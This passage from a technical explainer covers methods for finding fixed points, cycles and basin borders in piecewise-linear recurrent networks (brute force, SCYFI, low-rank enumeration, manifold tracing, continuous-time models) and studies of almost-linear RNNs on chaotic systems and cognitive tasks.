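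Depth was a serious obstacle in Phase 1, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, the organizers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. The compute budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, so it is not yet known whether the change was enough to make cumulant methods competitive.

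Team Puffi's Phase 1 entry in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* combines the two approaches. Because these networks have no biases, every activation scales with the input's length, so the team could average over the length exactly and only had to sample the direction. They ran up to 66,048 evenly spread directions through the network and used an analytic estimate of the ninth layer to correct the result at the last layer. In the team's own test on 50 networks, this correction lowered the squared error by about 18% (95% interval: 8% to 26%).

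A blog post by jamesrahenry, a contestant who placed 133rd of 311 in Phase 1, summarises other entries. One team replaced every approximation in the standard analytic method with its true value and found that it would still have placed only about fifth. Another team saved computation by ignoring rarely active units. Units active only once in a thousand runs had a disproportionate effect on later layers, and removing slightly too many of them doubled the error. These reports are second-hand and concern random networks, but they are a reason for caution about coverage, since patterns that account for 99.9% of inputs may still miss something that matters to the average.

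Success in the contest would not meet ARC's challenge for the 432-parameter network. That network has only 16 hidden units, while ARC's analytic methods work best in very wide networks. It also uses the same weights at all ten steps, and training has given those weights structure that random weights lack.

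## Finding fixed points, cycles and basins when the pattern keeps changing

ARC's networks produce an output after a fixed number of inputs. A network that models a neuron or the weather can run indefinitely, with no input or a constant one, and we want to know where it ends up and which starting states lead there. It may settle at a fixed point, repeat a cycle or behave chaotically, and a single run can cross many linear regions. We can still solve for the possible fixed points and cycles directly, because the network is affine in each region.

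### Solving for the fixed points of every region

In a PLRNN with a constant input x, a step from a state with mask D is

z_{t+1} = W_D z_t + c, where W_D = A + W D and c = U x + b.

A fixed point satisfies z = W_D z + c. For each of the 2^d masks of a network with d units, a brute-force search does three things:

1. It solves (I - W_D) z = c.
2. It keeps z if its signs match D and discards it as virtual if they do not.
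3. It computes the eigenvalues of W_D. The fixed point is stable if the spectral radius is below 1.

If I - W_D has no inverse, W_D has an eigenvalue of 1. The region's map then has either no fixed point or a continuous set of them, such as a line of states along which a network can store a number without drift.

If some eigenvalues are above 1 in absolute value and others are below, the fixed point is a saddle. States approach it along some directions and move away along others. Almost no run ends at a saddle, but saddles often lie on the borders between basins of attraction.

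Take two units that inhibit each other, with A = 0, W with rows (0, -2) and (-2, 0), and c = (1, 1). There are four systems to solve:

| Pattern assumed | Solution | Pattern of the solution | Eigenvalues of W_D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (1, 1) | 11 | 0 and 0 | Virtual |
| 10 | (1, -1) | 10 | 0 and 0 | Stable fixed point |
| 01 | (-1, 1) | 01 | 0 and 0 | Stable fixed point |
| 11 | (1/3, 1/3) | 11 | 2 and -2 | Unstable fixed point |

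If we start the network at (0, 0), it moves to (1, 1), then to (-1, -1), and keeps alternating between these last two states forever, even though it looks like a switch that keeps one unit on and the other off. A search for only fixed points cannot find this cycle.

### Extending the search to cycles

A k-cycle visits k different states and then repeats. Let D_1, ..., D_k be the masks of these states in order. Going once around the cycle returns z_1 to itself, which gives

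(I - W_{D_k} ... W_{D_1}) z_1 = (I + W_{D_k} + W_{D_k} W_{D_{k-1}} + ... + W_{D_k} ... W_{D_2}) c.

The bracket on the right has k terms, one for each time the network adds c. After solving for z_1, we apply the k maps in turn to get the other states, then check each state against its mask. The eigenvalues of the product on the left determine stability.

For the masks 11 and 00 in the example, the product is zero and the bracket is I, so z_1 = (1, 1) and z_2 = (-1, -1). Both match their masks. All the eigenvalues are zero, so the cycle is stable.

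Trying every pair of masks reveals two more 2-cycles. One alternates between (1/3, 1) and (-1, 1/3), and the other between (1/3, -1) and (1, 1/3). Both are saddles, with eigenvalues of 4 and 0 over two steps. After two steps, each unit's value depends only on its own earlier value. Viewed every second step, a value above 1/3 moves to 1 and a value below it moves to -1. A run therefore reaches a stable fixed point if one unit starts above 1/3 and the other below, and the stable 2-cycle if both start on the same side of 1/3. The lines z_1 = 1/3 and z_2 = 1/3 separate the basins. Runs that start on these lines end in a saddle cycle, except at the point where the lines cross.

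If we choose starting states at random from the square [-1, 1]², 5/9 of the runs end in the 2-cycle, so fewer than half end at a fixed point.

The brute-force method is exact apart from rounding, but it has to solve too many linear systems to be practical for any but small networks. Finding the fixed points of a 20-unit network requires solving about a million systems, and a 40-unit network requires about 10^12. A k-cycle in a network of d units has 2^(dk) possible combinations of masks, or about 10^30 for a 5-cycle in a 20-unit network. We can skip combinations that use the same mask at every step, because an isolated cycle cannot stay in one region, but this removes very few of them.

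### SCYFI

SCYFI, which Eisenmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with k random masks and solves the cycle equation. If the solution matches the masks and is neither a known cycle nor a repetition of a shorter one, SCYFI records it. Otherwise, SCYFI replaces the guessed masks with the solution's masks and solves again. After a set number of attempts, it restarts from new random masks. It searches for fixed points first, then 2-cycles, and so on up to a maximum length the user chooses.

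In the two-unit example, a search starting from mask 00 first gives the virtual solution (1, 1). That point has mask 11, so SCYFI solves for mask 11 next and finds the real fixed point (1/3, 1/3).

The search can also cycle through the same candidates without finding a fixed point. For example, the one-unit network z' = 0.5z + max(z, 0) + 1 has no fixed point, and its state grows without limit. The map for the inactive unit has a fixed point at 2, where the unit is active, and the map for the active unit has one at -2, where the unit is inactive. SCYFI would alternate between the two until it reached its limit on attempts. In larger networks, the search can repeat such a loop until it is restarted, even though a real fixed point exists elsewhere.

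Eisenmann and colleagues tested SCYFI on two-unit networks for which they could calculate the results by hand. They varied two weights over a fine grid, and the areas where SCYFI found stable 2-cycles and 3-cycles matched the calculated areas.

For larger networks there was no complete list of solutions to compare with, so they measured the number of mask combinations SCYFI tried before it succeeded:

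- **Longer cycles.** In networks with two units, the median number of combinations that SCYFI tried before it found a k-cycle grew in proportion to k. An exhaustive search takes exponentially longer as k increases.
- **More units.** The authors built networks with a known fixed point and searched for it. In networks whose weight matrices had norms (largest singular values) typical of trained PLRNNs, the count grew roughly with the square of the number of units. In networks with small norms and a stable fixed point, it grew even more slowly than the logarithm of the number of units.

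These counts measure how quickly SCYFI finds one solution, not how long it takes to find all of them, which matters more for a complete list.

SCYFI found a stable 39-cycle in a PLRNN that had 2^20 regions and was trained on recordings from a rodent neuron. The cycle corresponds to the neuron's spikes. An exhaustive search could not have found it, because there are more than 10^234 ways to assign a region to each of the 39 states.

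The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that SCYFI almost surely finds everything if it restarts often enough, because random restarts eventually draw every mask. Drawing one particular mask with probability 1 - ε takes about 2^d ln(1/ε) restarts. For 20 units and a probability of 95%, that is about 3.1 million restarts, three times the number of masks brute force would check. The guarantee does not rely on the virtual solutions.

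A second theorem covers two special cases in which SCYFI converges faster. In one, the weights and biases are all nonnegative, so every candidate solution lies in the region where all units are active, and SCYFI needs at most two attempts. In the other, the biases are positive, the weights between units are small and inhibitory, and some units are active in every candidate solution. Only the states of the remaining units are uncertain, so the search stays fast if few units remain.

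Both cases also require the norms of A and W to add up to less than 1. Under that condition, each step brings any two states closer together, so the network has exactly one fixed point and no cycles, and every run converges to the fixed point. Running the network would find it, so the theorem covers only networks that do not need a search. More than 95% of the 361 trained PLRNNs checked in the SCYFI paper had norms between 1 and 3, which puts them outside these conditions. The paper acknowledges that the reasons SCYFI works so well are not fully understood, and compares it to the simplex algorithm for linear programs, which is also much faster in practice than in its worst case.

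### Low-rank networks

Restricting the rank of the weight matrix W can make a complete search feasible. If W has rank R, we can write it as P Q^T, where P and Q each have d rows and R columns. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) prove that, for fixed R, solving at most on the order of d^R systems of R equations is enough to find every fixed point.

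The reason is geometric. At a fixed point of an ordinary ReLU network, the values before clipping are P y + b, where y = Q^T h has only R entries. Each unit's value is zero on a flat boundary in this R-dimensional space, so d units create d boundaries. They divide the space into at most

C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + ... + C(d, R)

regions, the same count that we used for a single layer of units with R inputs. All other masks are impossible at a fixed point. For each remaining mask D, we solve

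(I - Q^T D P) y = Q^T D b

and check the signs of P y + b.

For 100 units, the number of masks falls from about 10^30 to the following:

| Rank | Masks to check, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 5 | About 79 million |

We also need to list these regions without testing all 2^d masks. For rank 2, the boundaries are lines in a plane. Unless all the lines are parallel, every region has a corner where lines cross, so we can find every region by checking the patterns around each crossing.

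This enumeration finds every isolated fixed point, whereas SCYFI can miss some. Pals and colleagues used it to find all the fixed points of a rank-2 network trained to remember an angle after a brief input. The network stored the angle on an approximate ring of states. In a slightly imperfect ring, the stored angle typically drifts to one of a few stable points, so a complete list of fixed points shows which angles become indistinguishable in the long run.

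The theorem covers fixed points but not cycles. Each state in a k-cycle can lie in a different region, so the same argument leaves up to about d^(Rk) combinations of regions. That is far fewer than 2^(dk) when the rank is low, but still grows exponentially with the length of the cycle. This reduction also depends on W having low rank. Replacing a trained full-rank matrix with a low-rank approximation produces a different network, whose fixed points may differ from the original's.

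### Which units can stay active together

Another way to reduce the search is to ask which sets of active units could ever support a stable state. Threshold-linear networks, which Hahnloser and Seung as well as Curto and Morrison have studied as models of neural circuits, are a natural setting for this question. They run in continuous time and follow

dh/dt = -h + ReLU(W h + b).

The state stops changing when h = ReLU(W h + b), so these networks have the same fixed points as an ordinary ReLU network with the same weights.

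Suppose that only the units in a set S are active, and let W_S be the block of W that connects them. A fixed point then requires (I - W_S) h_S = b_S, with every entry of h_S positive, and every unit outside S must receive an input of zero or less. If we can choose the biases freely, we can always meet these requirements by picking any positive h_S, calculating the b_S that produces it, and giving the other units very negative biases. Whether S can support a stable fixed point therefore depends only on the eigenvalues of W_S, which must all have absolute values below 1 in discrete time or real parts below 1 in continuous time.

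If W is symmetric, removing units from the active set S can only narrow the range of the eigenvalues of W_S. So if a set fails the stability test, every larger set that contains it also fails. A single failing pair therefore rules out the quarter of all patterns in which both units are active.

In the two-unit example, each unit alone passes the stability test with an eigenvalue of 0, but the pair fails with eigenvalues of 2 and -2. In a network of 20 units that all inhibit each other with a weight of -2, every pair fails, so only the 21 patterns with at most one active unit, out of 1,048,576, can support a stable fixed point.

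The rule fails when W is not symmetric. Let W have rows (1.5, -2) and (1, -1). Unit 1 alone is unstable because it multiplies its own value by 1.5. When both units are active, unit 2 responds to unit 1 and inhibits it, so the eigenvalues have an absolute value of about 0.71. The larger set is therefore stable even though the smaller one is not. Trained networks rarely have symmetric weights, and Eisenmann and colleagues caution that restrictions such as binary weights or mutual inhibition give elegant theory but limit what a network can model.

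Even for symmetric weights, the test does not apply to cycles. The stable 2-cycle in the example passes through the state (1, 1), where both units are active, although no stable fixed point has that pattern.

### Tracing the borders between basins

We can list a network's fixed points and cycles without knowing which starting states lead to each one (its basin). Running the network from a grid of starting states is impractical in high dimensions, since ten points along each of 25 dimensions makes 10^25 starting states. In 2025, Eisenmann and colleagues published an algorithm that instead follows the borders between basins from one linear region to the next.

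The states that converge to a saddle form its stable manifold, and the states that came from it, if we run time backwards, form its unstable manifold. If a saddle has only one growing direction, its stable manifold has one dimension less than the state space, so it can separate two basins as a line separates two parts of a plane. The algorithm works as follows:

1. SCYFI finds a saddle.
2. In the saddle's own region, the stable manifold is the flat surface through the saddle along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. For the unstable manifold, the algorithm takes the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are above 1.
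3. The algorithm samples points on this surface and moves them into other regions, by running the network backwards for a stable manifold and forwards for an unstable one.
4. In each new region, it fits a flat surface to the points that arrive there. If the region's matrix has complex eigenvalues or too few eigenvectors, the surface can be curved, and the algorithm fits a curved one.
5. It repeats the last two steps from the new regions until it finds no more regions or reaches a limit.

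Running the network backwards requires the mask of the previous state, which is unknown. The algorithm first tries the current state's mask, calculates the previous state and runs it forward to check that it produces the current state. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries the mask of the calculated state, then flips units one at a time.

This only works if each state has exactly one predecessor. The one-unit network z' = 0.5z - 2 max(z, 0) + 1 fails because -0.5 and 1/6 both lead to 0.75. Its slopes, 0.5 and -1.5, have opposite signs, so the map folds the line of states over itself. In a larger PLRNN, the map is invertible if the determinants of W_D all have the same sign.

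An ordinary ReLU network never meets this condition, because each inactive unit gives W_D a zero eigenvalue. The determinant is then zero, and infinitely many states have the same successor. The algorithm therefore does not apply directly to ARC's networks or to the two-unit example above.

Eisenmann and colleagues encourage invertibility during training by adding a penalty for negative determinants. Applying the penalty to 1% of the regions, chosen from those visited during runs, made the determinant positive in almost all regions. The penalty hardly affected accuracy or training time on the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection. On a ten-dimensional damped oscillator, networks trained with the penalty learned significantly faster.

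The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that most systems described by differential equations can run backwards. This argument is good for networks that model physical systems but weaker for networks trained on a task, which may need to discard information. A network trained without the penalty may also not be invertible, so an analyst should check the determinants before using the algorithm on it.

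### Tests and the cortical neuron

Eisenmann and colleagues first tested the algorithm on two-dimensional maps. In two of these maps, a stable fixed point coexisted with a saddle cycle of three or four states. The border the algorithm traced matched the basin found by running the map from a grid of starting states.

In higher dimensions, the score uses relative distance, which is how close a run gets to the saddle divided by its initial distance from it. Runs that start on the stable manifold should get very close. The score is the share of random points with a larger relative distance than every sampled manifold point, minus the median relative distance (squared) of the manifold points. A perfect score is 1.

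| Training data | States | ReLUs | What lies on either side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 10 | Two stable spirals | 0.97 |
| Two-choice decision task | 15 | 6 | The two choices | 0.95 |
| Lorenz-63 | 3 | 20 | No separate basins reported | 0.78 |
| Cortical neuron | 25 | 6 | Spiking and rest | 0.76 |

The decision network's two stable states are 0.34 and 0.32 from the border, so neither choice is much easier to disturb. In the Lorenz-63 network, the traced manifolds closely resemble those of the original equations, even though the training data came only from the chaotic attractor. The network therefore learned something about the dynamics in parts of the state space that its training data didn't cover.

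The most demanding case is a network trained on recordings of a cortical neuron's membrane voltage. It has a stable 38-cycle that reproduces the spikes, and a stable fixed point that corresponds to the resting cell. The 24-dimensional stable manifold of a saddle forms the border between their basins. The resting state is about 1.2 from this border, and the lowest point of the spiking cycle is at least 2.3 from it. In the model, a disturbance large enough to start the spiking can therefore be too small to stop it at that point in the cycle.

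An experiment could test this prediction about the cell with brief pulses of current. But the distances are in the model's coordinates. A pulse would move the state in a particular direction, and the border may be much further away in that direction. The score of 0.76 also leaves some doubt about the border's exact position.

The same algorithm can detect chaos. If the stable and unstable manifolds of one saddle cross, the crossing point is called homoclinic, and the network stretches and folds nearby states, producing chaotic runs. The algorithm found such crossings in a two-dimensional map, where they can also be calculated by hand. In a network trained on human electrocardiograms, it found a crossing between the manifolds of two different saddles, and the paper concludes that the signal is chaotic. This shows chaos in the trained network, and it is evidence about the heart only if the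 network reproduces the heart's dynamics well. A crossing also does not guarantee lasting chaos, since runs may be chaotic for a while and then settle down.

Chaos also limits the algorithm, because a manifold can then fold infinitely often, and no collection of flat or smoothly curved pieces can represent it. In the worst case, the number of regions to trace doubles with each added ReLU, though trained networks seem to use only a small fraction of them.

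### Continuous time

A discrete network gives the state only at fixed intervals, which is awkward for data recorded at irregular times. Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, replace the step with a rate of change:

dz/dt = W_D z + c.

Inside a region, the state is a sum of exponentials,

z(t) = q_1 e^{λ_1 t} v_1 + ... + q_d e^{λ_d t} v_d - W_D^{-1} c,

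where λ_j and v_j are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of W_D, and the numbers q_j depend on the starting state. A fixed point is at -W_D^{-1} c, provided it lies in its own region, and it is stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. SCYFI needs only this change of equation to search for fixed points in continuous time.

The new difficulty is finding when a unit switches. Suppose the two mutually inhibiting units from the earlier example run in continuous time, with A = -I. They keep the same three fixed points, but (1/3, 1/3) is now a saddle with eigenvalues 1 and -3. If the network starts at (1/3 + δ, 1/3 - δ), with δ between 0 and 1/3, the units' sum stays at 2/3 while their difference grows as e^t. Unit 2 therefore reaches zero at t = ln(1/(3δ)), which is about 1.2 for δ = 0.1 and 3.5 for δ = 0.01.

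The stable 2-cycle disappears in continuous time. The difference between the two values never changes sign, so whichever unit starts higher stays on, and the diagonal z_1 = z_2 is the only border between the basins. In discrete time, the 2-cycle occurs because both units respond to each other at the same instant and overshoot. Long-run behaviour found in a discrete network may therefore come from its time steps rather than from the system it models.

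For most starting states, the equation for the switching time mixes several exponentials and has no simple solution. Standard root finders look for an interval over which the value changes sign, so they can miss a unit that dips below zero and returns within the interval. The simulation would then use the wrong matrix from that crossing on. Brändle and colleagues wrote a root finder that locates the earliest crossing by bounding the function over whole intervals.

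A repeating orbit in continuous time is called a limit cycle. To find one that passes through r regions, we place its starting point on an activation boundary. This makes one coordinate zero and leaves d - 1 unknown coordinates, plus the r unknown times spent in the regions. There are as many equations as unknowns, because a particular unit must reach zero at the end of each stretch and the final state must equal the first. To solve them numerically, we need to guess the sequence of regions and initial values for the unknowns. We also have to check that no other unit reaches zero earlier, since the equations do not rule this out.

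The authors call the resulting location exact. This is true of the equations, which involve no approximation, but the solver still has a finite tolerance. Finding a cycle took less than 15 seconds in their networks with fewer than 40 states and 30 ReLUs. A simulated run supplies a good guess for a stable cycle, but unstable cycles are harder to find because runs move away from them.

Continuous and discrete PLRNNs performed about equally well when the training data came at regular intervals from a simple spiking-neuron model. When they were trained on only a random 10% of the data points, the discrete network's error in reproducing the shape of the long-run behaviour rose from 3.3 to 15.3, while the continuous network's rose from 3.5 to 6.6. A continuous network trained on cortical recordings had both a spiking cycle and a stable fixed point. This agrees with the discrete result but doesn't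 independently confirm it, because the two studies share several authors and take their recordings from the same earlier work.

### Checking for missing solutions

| Method | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every isolated fixed point and every isolated cycle up to a chosen length | Longer cycles and chaos |
| SCYFI | Fixed points and cycles that satisfy the equations exactly | Any solution that its restarts do not reach |
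| Low-rank enumeration | Every isolated fixed point | Cycles, unless we extend the search |
| Manifold tracing | Borders between basins, up to fitting error | Saddles that SCYFI missed and regions that no sampled point enters |
| Continuous-time cycle solver | Limit cycles, up to the solver's tolerance | Cycles without a good initial guess |

One quick check for omissions from the list is to run the network from many random starting states and compare where the runs settle with the list. If 1% of starting states lead to an attractor, 500 runs have about a 0.7% chance of missing it. When a run has nearly settled into a cycle, substituting its masks into the cycle equation gives the exact cycle without a search. However, random runs rarely reveal saddles and can miss attractors with tiny basins.

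The other check uses the sign of det(I - W_D) at each fixed point. If every run eventually enters some bounded set and stays there, these signs add up to 1, provided no fixed point lies on an activation boundary and none has an eigenvalue of 1. A stable fixed point contributes +1, so a discrete network with two stable fixed points must have at least one other that contributes -1. In the two-unit example, this is the point (1/3, 1/3), so a search that returned only the two stable points would be incomplete. A total of 1 does not prove that a list is complete, because two missing fixed points with opposite signs would cancel.

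## Training networks with few switching units

The searches in the last section are hard because each additional ReLU can double the number of linear regions. If we can choose the network, we can limit the number of regions before training by giving only a few units a ReLU. *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Brenner, Hemmer et al., 2024) introduced this design as the almost-linear RNN (AL-RNN).

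### The AL-RNN and its region codes

An AL-RNN is a PLRNN with d units, of which only the last P have a ReLU. The others are linear, so they pass on negative values unchanged. The equation is still

z_{t+1} = (A + W D_t) z_t + U x_t + b,

but the first d - P diagonal entries of D_t are always 1. Only the last P entries can switch between 1 and 0, so there are at most 2^P regions instead of 2^d. A network with 20 units and two ReLUs has at most four regions, compared with about a million if every unit had a ReLU. The linear units add memory without adding regions.

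Each region has a P-digit code, with a 1 for each active ReLU unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Recording the code at every step gives a log of the run.

As an example with P = 2, take a network that adds up selected numbers. At each step it receives a number v between -1 and 1 and a mark m, which is 1 if the number counts and 0 if it doesn't. The linear unit z_1 holds the total, and two ReLU units control what enters it:

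- z_1' = z_1 + max(z_2, 0) - max(z_3, 0)
- z_2' = v + m - 1
- z_3' = -v + m - 1

If m is 0, both ReLU units output 0, so the total stays the same. If m is 1, the units receive v and -v, and the difference between their outputs is v, so the total changes by v one step later.

| Step | v | m | z_2 | z_3 | Code | Total z_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | -0.6 | -1.4 | 00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | -0.7 | 10 | 0 |
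| 3 | -0.9 | 0 | -1.9 | -0.1 | 00 | 0.7 |
| 4 | -0.2 | 1 | -0.2 | 0.2 | 01 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | -0.5 | -1.5 | 00 | 0.5 |

The code 11 never occurs, because v and -v cannot both be positive. In the other three regions, the first row of the step matrix is (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, -1), and the other rows are zero. All three matrices have the eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0, which show that the network stores a total. Only the codes show that it selects which numbers to add, but they leave out the sizes of the numbers, so a full explanation also needs the matrices.

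*Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) lists other quantities an analyst can get from such a log: the share of time spent in each region, the switching rate, and the stability of each region's linear map.

### How many ReLUs a chaotic system needs

Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues trained AL-RNNs to reproduce two standard chaotic systems, Rössler and Lorenz-63, as well as human electrocardiograms (ECGs) and functional MRI (fMRI) brain scans. During training, they regularly overwrote part of the network's state with the data, which kept the gradients under control. Afterwards, they normally let the networks run on their own. They then tested different values of P, comparing the shape and timing of the networks' long-run behaviour with the data.

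| Data | Total units | ReLU units at which the network worked well | Regions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Lorenz-63 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| ECG | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| fMRI | 50 | 3, in many cases | 8 in the example shown |

In the Rössler network, one region contains an unstable spiral that pushes the state outward until it crosses the boundary. The other region sends it back after about half a turn. The Lorenz-63 network has an unstable spiral in each of two regions and a saddle in a third region between them, which sends trajectories to one side or the other. Both networks closely match the simplest piecewise-linear versions of these systems, which Amaral and colleagues built by hand in 2006.

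An analysis of one trained network may describe features that result only from its random seed. Across 20 training runs, networks with few switching units had nearly the same fixed points and largest eigenvalues in each region, and the possible transitions between regions were identical. In standard PLRNNs, the locations of the regions varied greatly between runs.

The codes turn a run into a string of symbols, and the transitions between codes form a graph with one node per region. Brenner and colleagues proved that this description preserves important topological properties of the system. For example, a fixed point gives a constant code, and a cycle gives a repeating one. They also found the topological entropy, which measures how quickly the number of different code strings grows with their length, to be highly correlated with the largest Lyapunov exponent. But different states can share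 a code, and in the adding network a constant 00 can occur with any stored total.

The ECG network's three regions correspond to rising activity, falling activity and the Q wave, a small dip just before the main spike of a heartbeat. The largest eigenvalue has an absolute value of about 1.34 in the Q-wave region and 1.02 in the other two, so the state changes fastest in the Q-wave region. The network's largest Lyapunov exponent was 1.96 per second, close to the data's 2.19. The paper links the Q-wave region to the electrical activation of the wall between the heart's two main chambers. This link is plausible, but it is based on timing, because the network learned only from ECG signals.

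The smallest networks reproduce a system's overall structure but not its exact shape and timing. With ten ReLU units, the Rössler reconstruction became almost perfect, though the networks still visited only 45 of their 1,024 regions, and four regions covered 80% of the data. Most of the extra regions were in the part of the state space where the Rössler equations are most nonlinear.

Brenner and colleagues suggest choosing P by increasing it until performance levels off or by adding a penalty on ReLUs during training. Both methods gave the same P in their tests, though they say it remains unclear how to confirm that a network trained on real data is minimal. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) instead reduces piecewise-linear dynamics after training, guided by their fixed points.

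With so few regions, we can find every isolated fixed point by brute force. A network with two ReLUs requires solving only four linear systems, however many linear units it has, so a heuristic search such as SCYFI is unnecessary.

### Which tasks need switching

Brenner and Koppe used AL-RNNs to study how much nonlinearity different tasks require. They varied P from 0, which gives a linear recurrence, to the full number of units.

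In a network without ReLUs, each input's effect on the output is a fixed matrix times that input, so the network cannot perform some tasks perfectly, however it is trained. One example is the addition problem, a standard memory test in which the network receives a stream of numbers, two of them marked, and must output the sum of those two. This requires multiplying marked numbers by 1 and unmarked numbers by 0, but a linear network multiplies a number by the same coefficient whether or not it is marked.

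A similar argument applies to the second-argmax task. With two numbers, the task needs no switching, because the hand-built network's output is a single linear function of the inputs. With three numbers, reversing all the signs leaves the middle number in the same position but reverses the order of the scores from a linear network without biases. Such a network is therefore wrong on at least one of the two inputs, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. ARC's 32-parameter network, which has four ReLUs, reached 98.5%.

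Linear and nonlinear networks differ clearly on three of Brenner and Koppe's tasks. The copy task is the eight-symbol memory test described earlier. In the context task, a cue selects one of two rules, and the network then adds up 100 noisy numbers. It has to report the sign of the total under one rule and the opposite sign under the other.

| Network | Addition, mean squared error | Copy, symbols correct | Context task, accuracy |
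|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units, no ReLUs | 0.15 | 58% | About 50% |
| 50 units, 3 ReLUs | 0.0003 | 92% | About 95% |
| 50 units, 50 ReLUs | 0.0007 | 39% | About 95% |
| LSTM | 0.0009 | 54% | Not reported |
| GRU, a simpler gated network | 0.0006 | 69% | Not reported |

In the context task, the cue can shift a linear network's final score, but it cannot reverse the effect of the evidence. A linear network could still reach 75% by following one rule and always giving the same answer under the other. The 50% in the table therefore reflects the solution training found as well as the limits of linear networks.

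Training also explains the poor results with 50 ReLUs on the copy task. A large enough bias can keep a ReLU unit active at every step, which makes it linear, so a network in which every unit has a ReLU can imitate one with only three ReLUs. In the addition task, many units in such networks did move far from zero. In the copy task, training was highly irregular, with large gradients and sudden jumps in the loss.

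Using few ReLUs can also cause problems in training. Many networks trained on the addition task with a single ReLU never found a solution, and the best individual network had 50 ReLUs. A small P therefore improved typical performance on that task but not the best result. The comparison with LSTMs and GRUs is weaker evidence, because Brenner and Koppe did not aim to optimise performance and included those networks mainly for context.

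Other tasks hardly needed switching. Film reviews required no ReLUs. For handwritten digits and spoken commands, a moderate number of ReLUs helped a little, but giving every unit a ReLU reduced accuracy. The best AL-RNNs classified about 98% of the digits and 99% of the commands correctly, about the same as the gated networks.

### Reading the mechanism from the codes

In an addition network with two ReLUs, the code changes only at the two marked numbers. The state drifts slowly in one direction throughout the sequence, and each marked number shifts it to a parallel path. This is gating, as in the adding network above, but the trained network combines it with drift.

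Even a single ReLU allows 2^100 pattern sequences over 100 steps. If both marks are in the first half and the unit switches on only at the marks, 1,225 sequences are possible. A small P limits the number of regions, but the analysis is short only because the network also switches rarely.

Networks with only one linear unit and one ReLU unit reached up to 96% accuracy on the context task. In the network that Brenner and Koppe examined, the ReLU unit is active under one rule and mostly inactive under the other. These two states correspond to two linear regions, which integrate the same evidence with opposite signs. The cue determines which region the network is in, and therefore which rule it follows.

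A copy network with one ReLU uses one region while it reads or repeats the symbols and the other during the delay. It can retain every sequence only if small differences between states fade slowly. Brenner and Koppe report a largest Lyapunov exponent near zero on the network's cycle, so these differences barely fade in at least one direction during the delay. The two regions have largest eigenvalues of about 0.992 and 1.005, and alternating between them balances decay against growth.

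When the delay length varied, this solution no longer worked. Successful networks still stayed in one region during the delay but crossed several during recall. The codes from the recall phase identified the correct symbol about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The rest of the information must be in the continuous state, which the codes omit.

### Sharing regions between tasks

Brenner and Koppe also trained single networks on 11 short cognitive tasks at once, adapted from work by Driscoll and colleagues. Several tasks come in pairs, with the network responding in the direction of a stimulus in one version and in the opposite direction in the other. A linear network can learn either version but not both, because learning both would require it to reverse the effect of the same input.

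Networks without ReLUs solved two of the 11 tasks. A single ReLU improved nearly all the others, because one boundary could separate the two versions in several pairs. The best value of P depended on the amount of training data:

| Examples per task | Best-performing networks |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 to 8 ReLUs |
| 50 | 4 to 16 ReLUs |
| 500 | A ReLU in every unit, with 2 to 8 still competitive |

Brenner and Koppe attribute the advantage with little data to computations shared between tasks. They compared how often the networks used each region in each task. When P was small, related tasks had similar distributions, but with 64 ReLUs this overlap almost disappeared.

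The performance figures fit this explanation, but the overlap is weaker evidence for it. With one ReLU, the network has only two regions, so the 11 tasks have to share them. With 64 ReLUs, two states have different codes if even one unit differs, so tasks can appear unrelated even when their linear maps are almost the same. Comparing the matrices the tasks use would be a better test.

### Modelling a rat's decisions and neurons

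The context task resembles an experiment on rats by Rodgers and DeWeese. The rats heard sounds that differed in side and pitch. Under one rule a sound on the left meant "go", and under the other a low pitch did. Brenner and Koppe trained AL-RNNs on one session from one rat, with 723 correct trials and recordings from the auditory cortex. The networks were trained to make the rat's decisions and reproduce its neural activity from the same hidden state.

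In networks with over 99% decision accuracy, 97% of the trials with both cues went to regions used under only one rule, compared with 32% in unsuccessful networks. Across networks, this separation had a correlation of 0.66 with accuracy. In many of the networks, a single ReLU unit was active under one rule and inactive under the other.

The paper gives conflicting results for linear networks. The main text reports that they stay at chance. The appendix reports that they reached about 87% when they also modelled the neurons, and that linear networks with three units often solved the decision task perfectly when trained on it alone.

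These networks reached 87% accuracy because they answered "go" to any sound that was on the left or low. This strategy is always right when only one cue is present, and right for three-quarters of the combinations of rule and sound when both are present. If half the trials have both cues and all combinations are equally common, its accuracy is 87.5%.

The perfect score is harder to explain. If the trials have the same timing, a linear network's output for "go" is a sum of contributions from the side, the pitch and the rule. A high sound on the left means "go" only under the side rule, so the side rule must contribute more than the pitch rule. A low sound on the right means "go" only under the pitch rule, so the pitch rule must contribute more. No linear network can meet both conditions. Decision times varied, which may have helped, or "linear" may have a looser meaning in the appendix.

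The networks reproduced the neurons' activity about as well as the noise allowed. Recorded and generated spikes had a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.37 between two random samples from the same model. But the part of the model that converts hidden states into spikes also had five adjustable numbers for each trial. A simple classifier that used only the three main components of those numbers could tell "go" from "no-go" trials 86% of the time, so some information about the task was available outside the recurrent network. The results show that routing by rule is enough to produce these decisions and spikes, but the rat's brain may work differently.

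### Training a switching linear model alongside a network

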